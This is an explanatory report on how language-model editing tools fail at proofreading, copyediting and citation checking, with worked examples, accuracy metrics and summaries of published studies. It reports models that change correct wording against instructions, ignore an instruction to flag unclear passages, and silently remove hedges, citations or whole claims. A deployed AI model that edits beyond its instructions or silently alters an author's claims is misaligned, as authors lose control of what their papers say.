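# Language-model agents in academic editing: how proofreading and citation checking fail, and how to audit them

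## What an automated editor does, and the ways it can be wrong

Automated academic editing is the use of software to correct, restyle and check a scholarly manuscript before publication. Spelling checkers and reference managers have done parts of this work for decades. Researchers, journals and conferences now also use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that work in several steps and use other software. An author can hand over a whole manuscript and get back an edited file, a reformatted reference list and a report on doubtful citations.

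These tools miss errors and also introduce new ones into correct sentences and references. The new errors are harder to notice because the author has often finished checking the text by the time the software changes it. Most published tests used models from 2024 to mid-2026, which are older than the ones on sale now.

Publishers tend to treat language editing as a harmless use of AI. The STM Association, a trade body of academic publishers, sorts AI use into nine activities in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). One is correcting or formatting a manuscript to make its language clearer, which the association's earlier guidelines advise that authors need not disclose. Suggesting references is a separate activity, and none of the nine covers checking them. An error that software adds during a language edit can therefore reach a journal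 without any notice that software changed the sentence.

### How a language model writes, and what makes it an agent

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as sampling from the learned probabilities, so a model can return different edits when it is given the same manuscript twice.

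In the first stage of training, statements are not labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares the problem to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph. Such dates follow no pattern, so even the best program will get some wrong. A paper's year and page numbers are much like birthdays, so a model that writes a reference from memory can get them wrong. It can also produce a flawlessly formatted fabricated reference, meaning one to a work that does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts non-existent citations among its examples of "hallucination", the usual name for false output that a model presents as fact.

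A language model becomes an agent when other software lets it act. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, the model might request a database search, receive the result as text, and use it to decide on the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent plans and adapts with little or no human oversight. Many editing tools would not meet this definition and are closer to what *On the Creativity of AI Agents* calls workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps in advance. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a citation tool of this kind, with four stages that always run in the same order.

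The errors an automated editor can make depend largely on whether it rewrites a passage or looks something up. When a model rewrites a paragraph to correct one verb, it generates the whole paragraph again, token by token, including the words that should stay the same. Those words usually do stay the same, because the model has the original in its input and copying it is the most likely continuation, but no mechanism guarantees this. Developers can limit the rewriting by having the agent specify a single replacement, such as "makes" to "make", which ordinary software then applies without changing any other character. In a lookup, the tool sends a title to a database and receives a stored record, so the record does not depend on the model's guesses, although the model can still misread it or copy it incorrectly.

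### One passage, five tasks

Here is a short passage from an invented manuscript, with its two references. Harwood (2018), *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, is a real paper that compared 14 people's proofreading of a single essay. The work by Marlow and Itoh does not exist.

> Harwood (2016) showed that proofreaders makes very similar changes to the same essay. In a trial with 48 students, Marlow and Itoh (2021) found that having a second proofreader was something that removed 38% of the errors.
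>
> Harwood, N. What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay? Written Communication, 2016.
>
> Marlow, J., and Itoh, K. Second readers and residual error in student essays. Applied Editing Studies, 2021.

*Proofreading* corrects a text's spelling, grammar and punctuation and leaves the rest unchanged. The right output here only changes "makes" to "make". This is a minimal edit, the smallest change that removes the error. The numbers, names and dates are protected items and stay as they are, including the date that is wrong. In book and journal publishing, the word has a narrower meaning. *Proofreading versus Copyediting* (2015), a post on the *Chicago Manual of Style*'s blog, CMOS Shop Talk, describes a last reading of finished pages, partly to check that the previous corrections introduced no new errors. An automated editor that returns a finished file skips this last reading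 unless somebody adds it.

*Copyediting* also takes in text and returns it clearer and more consistent. For example, "Having a second proofreader was something that removed" becomes "a second proofreader removed". Guides disagree on how much further a copyeditor may go. CMOS Shop Talk includes logic and accuracy in the job and allows some rewriting. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* rules out fact-checking and any rewriting beyond what a sentence needs to be clear and grammatical. "Copyedit this" doesn't set these limits, so the instruction is part of the input. In *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025) had GPT-4o and two small open models proofread essays that professionals had already proofread. Their prompt repeated the professionals' instruction to fix errors and inappropriate wording but left out the accompanying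 ban on rewriting.

*Formatting references* means reordering and repunctuating the details of each work to fit a journal's house style, without changing the details themselves. Software has done this reliably for a long time. BibTeX, for example, stores each reference in plain text as labelled fields (author, title, year), and its program prints those fields in the journal's style. A language model instead writes the entry out afresh. Both entries above lack volume and page numbers, and the model should leave those gaps or report them rather than fill them with plausible numbers.

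*Checking that references exist* requires identifiers and databases to check them against. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication that leads to its current web page; Harwood's starts with 10.1177, the prefix of the publisher SAGE. A PubMed ID is a record's number in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Crossref is a non-profit organisation where most scholarly publishers register their DOIs, along with titles, authors and dates. OpenAlex is a free, open index of scholarly works that combines data from Crossref and many other sources. Semantic Scholar is the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for research papers.

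The check takes a reference and returns a verdict, preferably with the matching record. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who assess computing dissertations, describes the steps. The checker follows the DOI or web link and searches the indexes for the title, allowing for typos and altered subtitles. It flags the reference if the DOI or link is dead, or if no record matches the title. If the search finds a record, the checker compares its authors, year, venue, volume and pages with the reference. In the sample passage, the search finds nothing by Marlow and Itoh. It finds Harwood's paper, but with the date 2018, so the manuscript's entry is a corrupted reference, meaning a real work cited with a wrong detail.

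*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) automates these steps by scoring how closely the text of a reference matches records in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A failed search does not prove that a cited work doesn't exist, because no database holds everything. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) found this limit in the tools it tested. Mocan and colleagues use a separate label, "unvalidatable", for sources such as unpublished manuscripts. Records can also contain mistakes. The university repository that hosts Harwood's paper lists its pages as 1474-530, presumably a slip for 474-530, and a tool that relied on this record would introduce an error into a correct reference.

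*Checking that references support the text* means comparing the citing sentence with the cited work and judging whether the work supports it. Mocan and colleagues' tool has four possible verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported and not enough information. For the Marlow and Itoh citation, there is no text to read. The sentence citing Harwood is not supported, because the paper reports wide differences among proofreaders and the manuscript claims the opposite. Correcting the year to 2018 would not fix this.

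### Four outcomes, three rates

Any check that ends in "flag" or "don't flag" can turn out in four ways. Suppose a citation checker goes through 200 references, 20 of them faulty:

| | Faulty references | Correct references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (found) | 9 (false alarms) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 4 (missed) | 171 (rightly passed) | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty references that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct references that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 25, or 64%. An editor who follows up all 25 flags will waste time on 9 correct references, about one in three.

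Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of references that are faulty, which is 10% here. If the same tool checks 1,000 references that include the same 20 faulty ones, the base rate is 2%. The tool still finds 16 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct references, which adds 49 false alarms. Precision drops to 16 in 65, about a quarter.

Mocan and colleagues report real counts for a simpler task, identifying the sentences that contain a citation. Of 1,703 sentences, 578 had one. Pattern matching without a language model found all 578 and wrongly picked 12 of the other 1,125, so its detection rate was 100%, its false positive rate about 1% and its precision 98%. On the PDFs of ten preprints, the detection rate fell to 93%, and a citation missed at this stage never gets checked.

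A table like this is enough for a tool that only reports errors. A tool that edits can also damage correct text, and the three rates above do not measure that damage. Suppose a manuscript has 50 errors, and the tool corrects 45 of them but adds 8 of its own. Its detection rate is 90%, but the edited file has 13 errors, made up of five missed errors and eight introduced errors in places where the author had nothing to fix. A test that plants known errors in a text and counts how many disappear would score this tool at 90% without detecting the eight introduced errors. Finding them requires comparing the text before and after, change by change.

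Some changes belong to neither group, such as replacing one correct wording with another. This is overcorrection, and it may do no harm beyond annoying the author. Citation checkers can also introduce errors if they make repairs. *citecheck* (2026), for example, describes a tool that looks up reference records and then plans repairs to the manuscript's files.

### How people do on the same job

Human proofreaders both miss errors and introduce new ones. Harwood gave 14 people who proofread for students at UK universities the same real master's essay, written by a Chinese student who had received a bare pass. The essay was 2,511 words long, and they could skip 676 of those words. He told them to proofread as they normally would, had them explain their decisions aloud as they worked, and interviewed them afterwards. Only one had any formal training in proofreading.

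The proofreaders made between 113 and 472 interventions each. Harwood counted comments and marks in the margin as interventions, along with changes to the text. The proofreader with 472, whom he calls Jackie, left no comments. Moira, with 113, changed the text only 29 times and otherwise marked problems for the writer to solve. Sung and colleagues cite the range as 113 to 472 "changes", a small error that makes their citation only partially supported.

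Some of the 14 proofreaders made the essay worse. One changed "the experiments these experts employed" to "the experiments these experts have under". Two others rewrote a passage about marking student work and lost the writer's distinction between correcting selected errors and correcting all of them. Both native and non-native speakers of English introduced errors. Harwood gives examples but no count, so his study gives no human error rate to compare with a machine's. He also describes earlier work by Rebuck in which one proofreader made only four interventions, all of them wrong, and was generally positive about the result.

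Nine of Harwood's 14 proofreaders were part-time or temporary freelancers, four were volunteers and one counted as a professional, and the essay they edited was badly written. Experienced professionals also differ, though less. In a calibration exercise reported by Sung and colleagues, five of them revised the same eight essays, and the average number of words edited ranged from 40 to about 60. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2024), Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues had three professional editors revise the openings of 64 published papers on language technology. Their agreement averaged 0.32 on detection and 0.83 on correction. A test that scores software against one editor's version will therefore penalize many edits that another professional would have made.

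## Why models change sentences that were already correct

A language model asked to correct a text usually fixes errors and also changes correct wording. This overcorrection does more harm in a manuscript than in a language learner's homework, because a manuscript has fewer errors to fix and more words that the author chose for a technical reason.

*ScholarGEC*, a study by Kong, Wang and colleagues of software for correcting Chinese theses, gives an example from geology. In English translation, the faulty sentence describes a lake that "produces a some of mineral constituents" as its sediment settles. The only correction needed is to change "a some of" to "a series of". Three chatbots made that correction, but all three also changed other wording. ChatGPT 4o mini changed "produces" to "forms" and "mineral constituents" to "minerals". Qwen 2.5 wrote "mineral combinations", and ERNIE Bot 4.0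 wrote of sediments composed of minerals. "Mineral constituent" is a technical term in geology, so each chatbot removed a term that the author needed.

Correcting "a some of" is a minimal edit. Changing "produces" to "forms" is a fluency edit, which makes a grammatical sentence read more naturally. Researchers writing in a second language often want fluency edits, and copyediting allows them, but they are overcorrections when the instruction is to proofread.

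### Where the extra changes come from

A model that rewrites a whole sentence can change any word in it. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) attributes overcorrection to training, because learning to predict the next token favours fluent text and later training on instructions gives the model more freedom in wording. Kong and colleagues add that models that rewrite whole sentences tend to replace less common words with more common ones. Technical terms are rare in general text, which would explain why "mineral constituents" changed and "lake" did not.

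Rewriting whole sentences is only part of the reason models change correct ones. Kong and colleagues built a system that first marks the faulty words and then replaces only those. If it finds no error, it outputs a single marker and leaves the sentence unchanged. When they removed this step and had the system rewrite whole sentences, the share of correct edits fell only from 29.4% to 26.7%.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, asked models to list faulty passages with corrections, so the models did not need to rewrite correct sentences. They still listed correct passages, often giving reasons such as "more formal" or "more standard". The study concludes that the models have no stable standard for deciding whether a passage needs changing, and that asking for corrections makes them more likely to change it.

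Telling a model to make only one kind of change does not reliably prevent it from making others. Staruch and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to remove stray spaces from standard collections of corrected sentences. Their prompt told it to change only the spaces, but it made other changes in 6% to 8% of the sentences. On inspection, most of these changes (72% to 81%) repaired real errors that the human correctors had left, but 10% to 13% either failed to fix a mistake or added one.

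### How researchers score grammar correction

To measure overcorrection, people first correct a set of sentences, and their version becomes the reference. Software then lines up each original sentence with the model's version, extracts each difference as an edit, and checks whether the reference contains the same edit. It counts an edit that is not in the reference as wrong, and a reference edit that the model did not make as missed. The two standard programs are the M2 scorer, from 2012, and ERRANT, from 2017, which also sorts edits into 25 types such as verb tense and punctuation.

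For the lake sentence, the reference has one edit, and ChatGPT's version has three. Precision (P) is 1 in 3 here, because only one of the model's edits matches the reference. Recall (R), another name for the detection rate, is 1 in 1. The usual score combines them:

> F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The 0.5 in F0.5 means that recall counts half as much as precision. ChatGPT's version scores 38 out of 100. It would have scored 100 if it had made only the one correct edit. Staruch and colleagues attribute the weighting to the benchmarks' origin in language teaching, where a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed error.

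Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested how far a prompt can move these numbers. They ran six commercial models and one small open model on the development set of BEA-2019, a standard benchmark made up mostly of sentences by learners of English. The first prompt just asked for all grammatical and spelling errors to be fixed. The second told the model to make the smallest possible edits and ruled out paraphrase and changes of style. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, precision rose from 49.62 to 65.61 and recall fell from 53.82 to 31.92:

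> Plain prompt: 1.25 × 49.62 × 53.82 / (0.25 × 49.62 + 53.82) = 50.41
>
> Minimal-edit prompt: 1.25 × 65.61 × 31.92 / (0.25 × 65.61 + 31.92) = 54.17

For every 100 errors in the reference, the plain prompt produced about 54 matching edits and 55 others, while the minimal-edit prompt produced 32 matching edits and 17 others. The minimal-edit prompt therefore removed 38 unwanted edits but also lost 22 wanted ones, and the F0.5 score improved. Kai and colleagues prefer F1, which weights precision and recall equally and would fall from 51.6 to 42.9 with the same change. The better choice depends on whether the author reviews each edit. Recall is worth more if they do, because they can reject bad suggestions, but an author who accepts a finished file needs precision.

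### What reduces overcorrection, and by how much

The minimal-edit instruction is the easiest remedy to apply. It raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model that Karpo and Chernodub tested except Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about the same with or without it. They then added examples and a list of permitted error types to the prompt, and sent sentences in batches. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, filtered the model's output without changing the model, while Staruch and colleagues retrained the model. In the table, each of the first four rows starts from the result of the row above.

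| Remedy | Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 → 65.6 | 53.8 → 31.9 | 50.4 → 54.2 |
| Eight worked examples | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 → 63.1 | 31.9 → 37.4 | 54.2 → 55.5 |
| List of 25 error types | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 → 62.7 | 37.4 → 36.5 | 55.5 → 54.8 |
| 60 sentences per request instead of one | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7 → 65.3 | 36.5 → 40.5 | 54.8 → 58.2 |
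| Vote among eight versions | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| Error-free sentences in training | Gemma 2 9B | 60.7 → 71.4 | 58.8 → 53.4 | 60.3 → 66.9 |

The voting row comes from the BEA-2019 test set and the others from the development set, so its scores can't be compared with theirs. With the same prompt and batch size, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.5 on the development set and 75.1 on the test set. Karpo and Chernodub also ran each setting only once, so differences of half a point mean little.

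*Examples and error types.* The examples were eight pairs of original and corrected sentences, including two where the original needed no correction. They recovered some of the recall lost to the strict instruction. The list of error types named and illustrated ERRANT's 25 types to define what counts as an error. It helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, two of the strongest models in the test, and Opus gained half a point.

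Karpo and Chernodub sent many sentences in one request to save money and found that most models then edited less. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share of sentences left untouched rose from 34% to 51% for Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 44% to 81% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Only about a third of the sentences were free of errors, and Qwen3-8B's recall dropped to 11%. The three strongest models did best with batches of 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited slightly more in large batches, but more accurately. Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, leaving less for stylistic changes. They used unrelated sentences in shuffled order, so the effect on a connected page of a manuscript is unknown.

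The highest score in their study came from a prompt tuned by Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent under a researcher's guidance. Claude proposed changes one at a time and kept those that improved the score. Its prompt for Google's models replaced the 25 types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. With this prompt and batches of 15, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with 72.87 for the earlier prompt at the same batch size and about 56 for the plain request. The best fine-tuned single model, from Staruch and colleagues, scored 78.70. Good prompting can thus nearly match fine-tuning on this benchmark, but a prompt that works for one model may not suit another, as when the Gemini prompt cut Qwen3-8B's recall to 7%.

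Voting can remove some unnecessary edits. Goto and colleagues had one model correct each sentence eight times, with some randomness, and kept only the edits that appeared in a minimum number of versions. The idea is that a real error has few possible corrections, while stylistic rewrites differ from one attempt to the next. In their example, which begins "when the semester start", a single attempt by Llama 3.1 8B corrected "start" but also changed "can not" to "can't" and "travelling" to "traveling", and added irrelevant text at the end. Requiring edits to appear in seven of the eight versions left only the correction to "starts". On JFLEG, a benchmark that rewards fluent rewriting, voting raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36 to 59 but changed the scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B by less than a point. Voting cannot remove an unnecessary change that the model makes every time.

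Older neural networks corrected too little, so researchers used to drop error-free sentences from the training data. Staruch and colleagues instead paired each corrected sentence with itself, as an example of text to leave alone, which lowered the share of faulty sentences to about 40%. The table compares that mixture with training on faulty sentences only. For their best models, they trained on faulty sentences first and correct ones last, which requires careful tuning. A slightly higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in the last stage raised precision from 74% to 79% but cut recall from 50% to 32%.

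### Text with few errors or none

About two thirds of the sentences in BEA-2019's development set contain an error. Published professional text contains far fewer errors. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on 2 million characters of such text, mostly from Chinese government websites, and checked the flagged errors by hand. The products found an average of four real errors per 10,000 characters, compared with 49 in the benchmark the team later built.

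Precision falls when a text has fewer errors to correct, just as it does for a citation checker when fewer references are faulty. Goto and colleagues also tested their models on CWEB-G, a collection of website text with few errors. Without voting, Qwen3-8B's precision was 55% on BEA-2019 and 36% on CWEB-G, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 52% and 20%. Voting, which kept only edits that appeared in all eight versions, raised the CWEB-G figures to 42% and 38%, so more than half of the edits that each model made every time were still absent from the reference.

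The CLFEC benchmark includes paragraphs with no errors at all, where the right number of edits is zero. Kai and colleagues counted the edits per 100 characters that four large models made there:

| Set-up | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.7 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Language first, then facts with web search | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Language and facts together, with web search | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
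| Agent | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Paragraphs in the benchmark average 466 characters. At these rates, a model with only a prompt makes about two unnecessary edits in a clean paragraph of that length, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the two-step set-up makes five. Kai and colleagues attribute the two-step result to repetition, because the second step looks for errors in text that the first has already corrected. An author who runs a proofreading tool twice could get the same result.

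The agents had to scan the paragraph and write a to-do list before editing, and Kai and colleagues credit this planning with filtering out changes that were only a matter of taste. They report that it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's edits on clean text by 64%, but that figure compares the agent with the single-step search set-up. Compared with the plain prompt, the agent set-up cut DeepSeek-V3.2's edits by about 15% and more than doubled Qwen3-235B's. Only GLM-4.7 improved greatly, to about two unnecessary edits in every three paragraphs.

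Academic vocabulary is a further problem. Kong and colleagues tested four small open models on data drawn from about 1,000 master's and doctoral theses, and only 19% to 26% of the models' edits matched the reference (their precision). Their full system, which marks errors before correcting them and gives the model relevant facts from the discipline, reached 29% to 38%. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the plain models had no training on theses. For Llama 3 8B, that training alone raised precision from 19% to 24%, and the rest of the system raised it to 29%.

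Twenty volunteers also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the corrected text kept its terminology. The plain Llama model scored 1.9, the full system 4.0, and the system without the disciplinary facts 2.9. These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the ratings suggest that a model keeps technical terms better when it has some information about the field, which an author can supply by listing the terms in the prompt.

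### Good edits that the reference lacks

All of these precision figures count a good edit as wrong if the reference doesn't contain it, a limit that Kai and colleagues acknowledge for their own benchmark. References also contain mistakes. Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5% to 6% of the examples in three standard data sets have faulty corrections, based on the changes Llama made when it was supposed to be removing spaces. In the sentence about the semester, students "can not get away from" the sunshine, and the reference changes this to say they cannot "get over" it. This is a doubtful improvement, but ERRANT counts a missed error against any model that leaves the phrase alone.

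The score also doesn't measure how much damage an edit does. Changing "produces" to "forms" receives the same penalty as dropping "mineral constituents" or reversing a paper's finding.

In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) propose judging the corrected sentence as a whole. They compared scoring programs on SEEDA, a collection of human judgements of grammar correction systems. On its basic set of 12 systems, scores from one program, ERRANT, had a correlation of 0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two sets of fluent rewrites were added, the correlation fell to −0.58, because ERRANT gave low scores to rewrites that people liked. Their own program, SURE, reads the original and the correction without a reference correction, and scores grammar, faithfulness to the meaning, and fluency. Its correlation was 0.93 on the basic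 set and 0.98 with the rewrites added.

SURE was trained on 2,400 comparisons on which three language models had agreed. The models' judgments of overall quality matched human preferences in 83% of the SEEDA comparisons, but their judgments of faithfulness matched in only 56%, little better than chance. In a smaller check, four people reached a consensus on faithfulness in 25 cases, and the models' judgments matched that consensus in 21. Ryu and colleagues also found that training on rewrites made SURE 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate at comparing two traditional correction systems, whose changes are more local.

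Outcome scoring therefore suits copyediting better than proofreading. It credits good rewrites fairly but does not count the correct words the model replaced. Testing the model on error-free text measures these replacements more directly, because every edit is unnecessary and the original text is the only reference needed.

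## When copyediting changes what a paper says

A copyeditor may reword a correct sentence to make it clearer. The change is harmful only if it alters the claim, drops information or makes the sentence no longer sound like its author. Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen, found several such changes in her article when a journal returned it after a "light text edit" with Paperpal Preflight, an automated tool for academic writing.

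Rettberg's article was about how generative AI makes writing more uniform. The tool replaced "demonym", a word for the inhabitants of a place, with "denomination", and changed the name "Perez y Perez" to "Perez and Perez". It edited her quotations from other people and changed the meaning of one. It also made the spelling American, although the journal was European and its guidelines asked only for English. It changed "don't" to "do not", and "so" to "thus" or "therefore". Rettberg found a few good edits, but she had to go through hundreds of small changes and reject most of them.

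The table gives an example of each kind of damage. The technical term comes from Rettberg's article, and the other examples are invented.

| What the edit damages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technical term | demonym | denomination |
| Hedge | The drug may reduce relapse. | The drug reduces relapse. |
| Scope | In this sample, older patients recovered faster. | Older patients recover faster. |
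| Number | The error rate fell by 5 percentage points. | The error rate fell by 5%. |
| Negation | The treatment did not help every group. | The treatment did not help any group. |
| In-text citation | Diaz (2019) saw the effect in mice, and Okafor (2021) in rats. | The effect is well known in rodents. |
| Voice | I don't trust this survey, so I left it out. | Exclusion of the survey reflects reliability concerns. |

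The edited sentences are all grammatical, so someone who reads only the new version has no reason to question them. The change to the number looks as if it only shortens the sentence, but it changes the result. An error rate that falls from 20% to 15% has fallen by 5 percentage points, whereas a 5% fall would leave it at 19%. Hedges, words such as "may" that show how sure the author is, can also look like padding, but *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) argues that they can define a claim and adds that disciplines differ in how they express doubt.

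In some fields, capitals and italics carry information. The editors who resigned from the *Journal of Human Evolution* complained that its publisher, Elsevier, had started using AI in production in autumn 2023 without telling them, according to NeuroDojo's *Elsevier turns generative AI loose on manuscripts for no discernable reason* (2024). Papers that the editors had already formatted correctly came back as proofs with no capitals on the names of sites, countries and geological epochs, and no italics on species names.

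### Eight paragraphs and three editors

Anecdotes like these don't show how often an edit helps or harms. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, August, Gray and colleagues (2026) counted both. They took the second paragraph of the introduction, methods, results and discussion from each of two draft manuscripts on sexual and reproductive health by Ugandan researchers. A professional copyeditor, the free version of Grammarly and U-M GPT (the University of Michigan's private service running GPT-4o) then edited the eight paragraphs.

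The prompt, from October 2024, instructed the model to correct the text and improve its clarity, flow and style, but to leave any unclear passage alone and report it. Four of the researchers then agreed on a category for each change and on whether each readability change made the text better or worse.

| | U-M GPT (GPT-4o) | Grammarly | Professional copyeditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrections | 3 | 1 | 0 |
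| Grammar corrections | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Readability changes | 83 | 5 | 21 |
| – better | 51 (61%) | 2 | 19 (90%) |
| – neutral | 20 (24%) | 3 | 1 |
| – worse | 12 (14%) | 0 | 1 |

The model made more good readability changes than the copyeditor did, but it also made 12 harmful ones, an average of 1.5 per paragraph. It removed ten pieces of key information from one of the manuscripts, including in-text citations and a reference to a table. The researchers added removed information as a category during the analysis and left it out of their totals.

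The copyeditor flagged seven passages as unclear. The model flagged none, despite its instructions, and August and colleagues note that it revised unclear text according to its own interpretation. This is worse than leaving the text alone, because a fluent guess hides a problem that the author could have seen in the original wording.

The sample is very small. Even if the 83 changes were independent, the harmful share could be anywhere between about 8% and 24% by chance alone, and changes by one model to the same few paragraphs are not independent. The judges also belonged to the team that ran the training programme in which the copyeditor worked, and August and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured her. She saw each whole manuscript, while the model saw one paragraph at a time. GPT-4o is also far behind today's models. The study is good evidence that ordinary use of a model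 produces harmful edits, but its percentages are rough.

The number of changes is a poor sign of harm, because professional editors also make many. *Style as a Confound* (2026) draws on 135,389 documents written by non-native speakers and corrected by an editing service. In a subsample of 6,000, the median document received 196 edits, but the median length changed by only 6.5 words.

### Whether a grammar edit shifts the meaning

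*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models change a text's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. One of the five prompts asked the model to revise the essay for grammar.

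They measured the change in meaning with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced the lists for all the drafts and revisions to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts differ most, and drew each revision as an arrow from the draft to the revised text. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

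This measure is a weak test of whether a claim has changed. Embeddings also respond to vocabulary and tone, so a formal rewrite that keeps every claim can move a text's embedding a long way, and deleting "not" may barely move it. The comparison with people is also uneven for grammar edits, because the students were revising their arguments and had not been asked to correct only the grammar.

The size of the shift also depends on the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues' "minimal" prompt was an instruction to rewrite the essay at a similar length, not to make minimal edits. The grammar prompt produced much smaller shifts. With one of the two embedding models, GPT-5 mini's average shift was about 0.05 for a grammar edit and at least 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrite. With the other embedding model, grammar edits by the three language models shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's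 feedback. With the feedback, the shift rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models had a reason to change more than grammar.

The before-and-after examples are stronger evidence than the arrows. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also deleted "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation that the student hadn't mentioned. Asking for grammar corrections therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve the claims. Abdulhai and colleagues say that conclusions often changed but don't count the changes, so the rate for grammar edits is unknown.

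### How the request changes the strength of a claim

Models can make an author's claims stronger or weaker, depending on what the author asks for. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, wrote three suitably cautious paragraphs about invented data and asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Each of the 45 revisions removed a hedge, added a promotional word or added a number not in the data. GPT-4o mini added 54 promotional words and removed 96 hedges in 30 revisions. GPT-5.2 added only two promotional words in 15 revisions but removed 55 hedges.

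When the prompt also told the models to stay within the evidence, they added no promotional words, but 60% to 63% of the revisions still failed. A program scored the revisions by counting words from a list, so even cutting "may possibly" to "may" would count as a failure. The word "compelling" also invites a stronger claim.

Published abstracts have changed in the same direction. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that ten common hedges became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Language models removing hedges could explain this, but authors may also have changed how they write for other reasons.

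Asking a model to prepare a paper for peer review has the opposite effect. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, explicitly denying them as originally stated. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 12% and 0.4%. The models saw only the paragraph, so they could not know what evidence the rest of the paper contained.

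Plain polishing was much safer. When Liao and colleagues asked only for a polish, none of the 12 models added qualifications that the source did not support. In a comparison of prompts, six of the models softened 3% to 11% of the claims when asked to polish, and 14% to 33% with most of the prompts that mentioned review. Avoiding the word "review" is not enough, because GPT-6 Astra retracted claims just as often when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph instead.

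Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected an overstated claim or explanation, although most of the qualifications it added were redundant. An author would want to know about an overstated claim, but a copyeditor would raise it in a comment and let the author decide whether to change it. When a model silently rewrites the sentence, the author doesn't get to make that decision.

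Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, ran a much larger test of a current model. They needed papers with better wording and unchanged content for an experiment on software that predicts whether papers will be accepted, so they had GPT-6 Luna polish 128 machine-learning papers. They instructed it to keep every number, equation, citation and hedge. A program then compared these items before and after, and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the meaning, the strength of the claims and the attribution were the same.

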